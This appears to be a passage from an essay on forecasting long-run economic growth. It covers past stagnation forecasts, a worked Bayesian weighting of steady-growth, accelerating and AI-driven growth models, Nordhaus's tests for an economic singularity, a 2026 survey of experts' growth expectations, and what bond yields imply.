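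The economist Alvin Hansen made a similar error in December 1938, in his presidential address to the American Economic Association. He argued that growing populations, new territory and new inventions had given businesses reasons to invest. But the American frontier had closed, and population growth had fallen from about 17 million people in the 1920s to about 9 million in the 1930s. He expected weak investment and lasting unemployment, a condition he called secular stagnation, unless there were more inventions or more government spending.

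Hansen gave no growth rate for later decades, so his error can't be calculated exactly. But someone who expected the population growth of the 1930s to continue would have predicted about 150 million Americans in 1960, and the census counted 179 million. Unemployment was close to 20% when he spoke and averaged under 5% in the 1950s. Wartime spending ended the depression, which is consistent with his theory, but the long boom after the war is much harder to reconcile with it. If Philippon is right that the trend in US productivity turned upwards in 1933, the acceleration Hansen missed had begun five years before he spoke.

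These forecasts of stagnation don't seem to be isolated mistakes. Pritchett and Summers point to the pervasive pessimism about Africa in the early 2000s, shortly before most of the world's fastest-growing economies were African. They also found that slow growth persists even less than fast growth. The coefficient relating a country's growth in one period to its growth in the next was 0.44 for above-average growth and only 0.07 for below-average growth.

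### Causes of the errors, and how to check for them

Von Foerster, Malthus and Hansen all left out a variable that was about to change. A forecaster can check for this by splitting the total into parts and projecting each separately. For population, the parts are births and deaths. In 1975, birth rates were falling in many countries, which was a reason to doubt von Foerster's curve even though population was still above it. For GWP, the parts include population, catch-up growth and growth at the frontier.

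The check depends on knowing which parts matter. Malthus could in principle have noticed France's early fall in fertility, but he had no measure of productivity, and nobody had yet seen productivity grow fast enough for long enough to matter.

The Soviet, Japanese and American productivity forecasts have a different problem. In each case, forecasters treated a change that raises the *level* of output as evidence that growth would be permanently faster. To avoid this mistake, a forecaster should ask what has to keep rising for growth to continue, and whether it can, as Jones did for American schooling and research. The answer can show that growth will have to slow, but it rarely shows when.

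People are more likely to predict a country's future dominance when its growth is unusually high, and good luck is more common in such periods. Most books about Japan's future dominance, for example, were written when it was growing unusually fast. Correcting for this selection means comparing the country with every other country that grew as fast, including those that later stalled, and choosing that group before looking at what happened to them. Japan's group would include Brazil, which grew by 5.2% a year from 1967 to 1980 and then stagnated.

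People are also more likely to remember a forecast of infinite population than a projection that was 5% off, so a collection of famous failures exaggerates how badly forecasters do. The comparison across all countries gives a fairer idea of the normal error. In Pritchett and Summers's twenty-year regression, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points a year. Compounded for twenty years, an error of that size makes the income forecast about 36% too high or 26% too low.

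The data used in a forecast can also change afterwards. Malthus assumed seven million people in Britain, but the first census counted 10.5 million three years later. In 2001, US statisticians lowered their estimate of productivity growth in 2000 from 4.3% to 3.0%, after forecasters had used the higher figure. Tests of forecasting methods on past data should therefore use the figures available at each date, as Edge, Laubach and Williams did.

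Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed to have passed a test of this kind. They wrote that Charlemagne could have used their equation to predict the date of infinite population to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But nobody in Charlemagne's time had an estimate of world population. Modern scholars made those estimates, sometimes by assuming a smooth curve, so the test is partly circular. The equation also fails when run backwards, since it implies a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

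These checks are better at identifying a trend that is about to end than at predicting faster growth. Regression to the mean, the most reliable rule in this record, would have made the error of 1800 worse. Average growth in the preceding centuries was close to zero, so a forecaster who applied the rule to Britain would have expected its modest growth to fade. The rule works for individual countries as long as the average for all countries stays roughly constant. Explosive growth would raise that average, and comparisons between countries provide little evidence about whether this will happen.

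## Turning fitted models into a probability of acceleration

Many of the worst past growth forecasts extended a single trend. A forecaster who can't tell which model is right can instead weight several models and adjust the weights using recent data.

The procedure starts with an event precise enough to check later, such as GWP growth of at least 30% in some year before 2100. The forecaster lists models that disagree about the event and gives each a starting weight, so that the weights add up to 100%. The next step is to ask how probable each model made the data that have since arrived:

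new weight = old weight × probability the model gave to the data, rescaled so that the weights again add up to 100%

The probability of the event is then the sum, over all the models, of

new weight × probability of the event if that model is right

The last step is to repeat the calculation with other starting weights, because the first set was a judgement.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. It has three models:

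- **Accelerating curve.** Growth averages 4%, 5% and 6% in three successive decades, and the chance of explosive growth by 2100 is 90%. (Roodman's own fit, with its median explosion year of 2047, would put it higher.)
- **Steady growth.** Growth averages 3% in every decade, and the chance of explosive growth is zero.
- **AI regime change.** Growth averages 3% until AI can replace most human labour, which had a 2% chance of happening in each of the three decades. The chance that such AI arrives by 2100 is 60%, and the chance that explosive growth follows is 50%, which makes 30% overall.

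In every model, a decade's actual average differs from the prediction by a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points.

Suppose growth then averages 3% in all three decades. If the errors follow a bell curve, missing by d points is less probable than an exact hit by a factor of

exp(−d² / (2 × 1.5²))

The curve misses by 1, 2 and 3 points, which gives factors of 0.80, 0.41 and 0.14. Their product is 0.045, so these three decades were about 22 times less probable under the curve than under steady growth. The AI model gives the same forecast as steady growth if its trigger does not occur in any of the three decades, which has a probability of 0.98³, or 0.94.

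| Model | Starting weight | Fit relative to steady growth | New weight | Chance of explosive growth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating curve | 30% | 0.045 | 2% | 90% | 2% |
| Steady growth | 50% | 1 | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| AI regime change | 20% | 0.94 | 27% | 30% | 8% |

The total probability of acceleration is about 10%, down from 33% before counting the three decades of ordinary growth. Those decades are almost no evidence for or against the AI model, because it is about what happens after an event that hasn't occurred yet. The AI model's share of the weight rises because the curve loses so much.

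Allowing for larger random shocks hardly improves the curve's relative fit. Roodman's estimates imply a standard deviation of about 10 points for a single year, or roughly 3.2 for the average of a decade, which makes a miss of 3 points unremarkable. But a model that spreads its probability over a wide range of outcomes gives little to each one. With a standard deviation of 3.2 for the curve and 1.5 for the others, the curve's relative fit is 0.053.

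The starting weights matter much more.

| Starting weights (curve / steady / AI) | Chance before the three decades | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| 30 / 50 / 20 | 33% | 10% |
| Equal thirds | 40% | 16% |
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 75% | 26% |
| 30 / 68 / 2 | 28% | 2% |
| 10 / 20 / 70 | 30% | 23% |

The data do much to distinguish the curve from steady growth, but they barely change the odds between steady growth and AI, which were 2.5 to 1 before and 2.7 to 1 after. Two people who disagree about AI will therefore still disagree after seeing the same growth record. The 30% inside the AI model matters just as much. If it were 60%, the answer in the first row would be 18% instead of 10%.

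The comparison is fair only if the forecaster fitted the curve to data from before the three decades. The calculation also treats the decades as independent. If one long slowdown caused all three misses, counting only the last and largest miss is more accurate and gives a final probability of 13%.

### Statistical forecasts for the next century

To be realistic, the steady-growth model needs a range around its central forecast. Climate economists also need such a range, because the damage from warming depends on how much people will produce a century from now.

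*An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics* (Müller, Stock and Watson, 2019) uses income per person in 113 countries, with up to 118 years of data ending in 2017. It removes fluctuations shorter than about 15 years and splits what remains into a global factor, close to the average of the rich OECD countries, and each country's position relative to that factor. The global factor's growth rate can drift over time, and most countries move very slowly towards a common level.

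Their median forecast is that world income per person grows by 2.0% a year over the next hundred years, with a 67% interval of 1.1% to 3.0%. That interval is wide, because over a century income triples at the bottom of it and rises 19-fold at the top. For the United States, the 67% interval is 0.6% to 2.7% over fifty years and 0.7% to 2.6% over a hundred.

Müller and colleagues checked the method by fitting it to data up to 1977 and forecasting the following decades. About half the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted range, so the forecasts were too optimistic. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well. These checks are a fair test of how countries move relative to one another, but they provide only six overlapping observations of the global factor, which is what matters for an acceleration.

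*Uncertainty in forecasts of long-run economic growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compared a survey of experts with a statistical method and found more uncertainty in both than climate studies usually assume. Its median forecast for growth in world income per person from 2010 to 2100 is 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

If the forecast follows a bell curve, such figures imply that explosive growth is very unlikely. Suppose income per person grows by 2% a year for eighty years and then by 30% a year for ten. Average growth over the ninety years is 4.8%, about 2.4 standard deviations above the median. An average that high has a probability of less than 1%, and most of that probability comes from futures in which growth is close to 5% throughout. If growth is 30% for the last twenty of the ninety years, the average is 7.6% and the probability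 is less than one in a million.

I would not read that last figure as evidence, and neither should a forecaster.

The probability of acceleration follows mostly from assumptions. The data begin in 1900, after the Industrial Revolution, so they contain no jump in frontier growth of the size in question. The method also assumes that growth will keep varying as it has since then. Mueller and Watson's *Measuring Uncertainty About Long-Run Prediction* makes this assumption explicit: average growth may wander, but the statistical process that produces it stays the same.

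Even the ordinary width of the interval depends partly on what the modelers assume about how far the growth rate of the global factor can drift. Müller and colleagues found that 118 years of data contain very little information about this drift, so their estimate barely differs from the one they assumed at the start. When they assumed more drift, the interval widened and the median fell, because the model then gave more weight to the recent slowdown in rich countries.

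A century without a transition is weak evidence that transitions are rare. Suppose they arrive at random, once every 300 years on average. A 118-year record would then contain none about 67% of the time, and the chance of at least one in the next hundred years would still be 28%. The century-scale intervals are best used as the steady-growth model's forecast for the case where no new regime begins.

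### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

A forecaster who wants to change the weight on the AI model before growth itself changes needs evidence on things that this model and the steady-growth model already predict differently. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, proposed several such tests for the United States. He defines a singularity as growth that keeps rising because of information technology, and dates its arrival to the year growth passes 20%. The results below come from his 2017 draft. The *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* published the article in 2021.

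Nordhaus first looks for a singularity in consumer spending. The cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, but cheap computing speeds up the whole economy only if people spend a growing share of their money on it. Among 89 categories of consumption since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose share slightly, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Information technology gained share as its prices fell, but the six categories within it showed no consistent pattern. Even a strong shift in spending could at most raise growth to the rate of the fastest-improving sector, so Nordhaus then looks for a singularity in production.

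Nordhaus examines whether information capital, such as computers and software, can replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, capital's share of income rises towards 100%. The economy then approaches the earlier case in which machines do every job, and growth rises without limit. In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerates, even though workers receive a shrinking share of output.

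| Sign to look for | What Nordhaus found | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Near 1, and impossible to tell reliably from 1 | Ambiguous |
| 2. Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| 3. Rising capital share of income | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990 and almost 0.5 since 2000 | Positive |
| 4. Capital rising ever faster relative to output | A slow fall since 1960, and little change recently | Negative |
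| 5. Information capital becoming a larger part of all capital | A rise, mainly in intellectual property, while the share of computers recently fell | Positive |
| 6. Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad acceleration up to 2014 | Negative |

The sixth test deals with the complaint that statisticians miss the benefits of digital technology. If they underestimate how fast computers improve, the missing gains should appear as unexplained productivity growth in the industries that use computers.

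In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share passes 80%. Nordhaus extends the trend since 2000 and finds that capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take twenty years. By the fifth test, the singularity is more than a century away.

These dates are sensitive to the elasticity, which the first test couldn't estimate precisely. Raising capital's share from 40% to 80% takes about 7,800 times as much effective capital per worker if the elasticity is 1.25, but 36 times as much if it is 2. AI that could do most jobs would presumably raise the elasticity itself, and a straight-line extrapolation of past capital shares doesn't account for that.

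### The same indicators in 2025 and 2026

Productivity growth has not changed. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) puts US TFP growth at about 1% a year over the five years to 2025, the same as Nordhaus's figure for 2000–2014. The sixth test also still looks negative, because few executives in the survey mentioned earlier had seen any effect from AI.

Computing has clearly changed, with the computing power available for AI doubling every seven months since 2022. This doesn't automatically count as a positive result on the fifth test, which measures the value of information capital, not its quantity. If computing power doubles while its unit price halves, its total value stays the same. For the same reason, falling prices of information goods are a sign of acceleration only if spending on those goods rises as they get cheaper.

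Capital's share of income needs a similar benchmark. To get from about 40% in 2015 to 80% by 2050, it would have to rise by 1.1 percentage points a year, more than twice as fast as in the years after 2000. A smaller rise could have other causes, as Nordhaus notes that housing and measurement problems may explain much of the earlier increase.

Productivity may also be a late signal. One economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues points out that firms adopting AI first spend heavily on retraining and new ways of working. The national accounts don't count the result as an asset, so measured productivity looks low until the investment pays off.

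In the worked example, suppose the AI model's weight is split equally between a gradual version, which would have produced more positive tests by now, and a sudden version, which would not. If the observed results are only 0.3 times as probable under the gradual version as under steady growth, the chance of explosive growth falls from 10% to 8%. Negative tests therefore lower the chance of explosive growth, but they can't rule out a change that gives little warning.

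### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. They asked for forecasts of annualized real US GDP growth from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030 and from the start of 2045 to the start of 2050. Respondents gave a median and, for some questions, a 10th and a 90th percentile.

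They also answered the question for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. According to the instructions, the scenarios describe what AI can do, and regulation or slow adoption could delay its use.

For the years to 2030, all four groups gave median forecasts of 2.4% or 2.5% overall and 3.3% to 3.7% in the rapid scenario. The table shows each group's median forecast for 2045–2050, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

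| Group | Average probability of rapid scenario | Growth, all things considered | Growth in rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% (0.4–5.0%) | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% (1.2–5.3%) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% (1.0–5.0%) | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 18% | 3.0% (1.0–5.0%) | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

Even if AI can do most human work by 2030, the typical economist sees only a 10% chance of growth above 7% two decades later. But a quarter of the AI experts see at least a 10% chance of growth of 15.9% or more in the rapid scenario. Nobody was asked for the chance of 30% growth, or about any year after 2050, so the survey doesn't provide a probability of explosive growth by 2100.

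Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the study's finding that only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts lies between the AI scenarios. The economists' GDP growth forecasts for 2045–2050 show how this can happen. Their medians differ by only 1.5 points, from 2.0% in the slow scenario to 3.5% in the rapid one, while their overall 80% range is 4.6 points wide. By a rough calculation from these figures, about 8% of the variance lies between scenarios. In the worked example's terms, economists disagree less about the 60% chance that the AI arrives than about the 50% chance that explosive growth follows.

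A forecaster who has already updated on the growth record should not treat the survey answers as fully independent evidence, because respondents based them partly on that record. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists cited shortages of energy and chips, and the decades that earlier technologies took to spread. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Superforecasters relied most on historical trends.

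The sample is also small and self-selected. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts to get these 121, and reweighted the economists' answers because younger and European economists were more likely to take part.

### What interest rates can reveal

Financial markets offer another source of expectations. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders have to offer them a higher return. In the standard model of saving, in its simplest form,

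real interest rate = impatience + expected growth of consumption

If people discount the future by 1% a year, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. Some economists therefore argue that if long-term real rates are low, investors don't expect explosive growth.

The argument from bond yields works well against the view that explosive growth is nearly certain, but poorly against a modest probability of it. Suppose explosive growth would mean twenty years of 2% growth followed by ten years of 30%. If investors think this has a 50% chance, the model raises the yield on a thirty-year bond by about 2 percentage points. If they think it has a 10% chance, the yield rises by only about 0.3 points, because the bond keeps almost all of its value to them in the other 90% of futures. Inflation risk, government borrowing and central-bank policy can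 all move long-term yields by that much.
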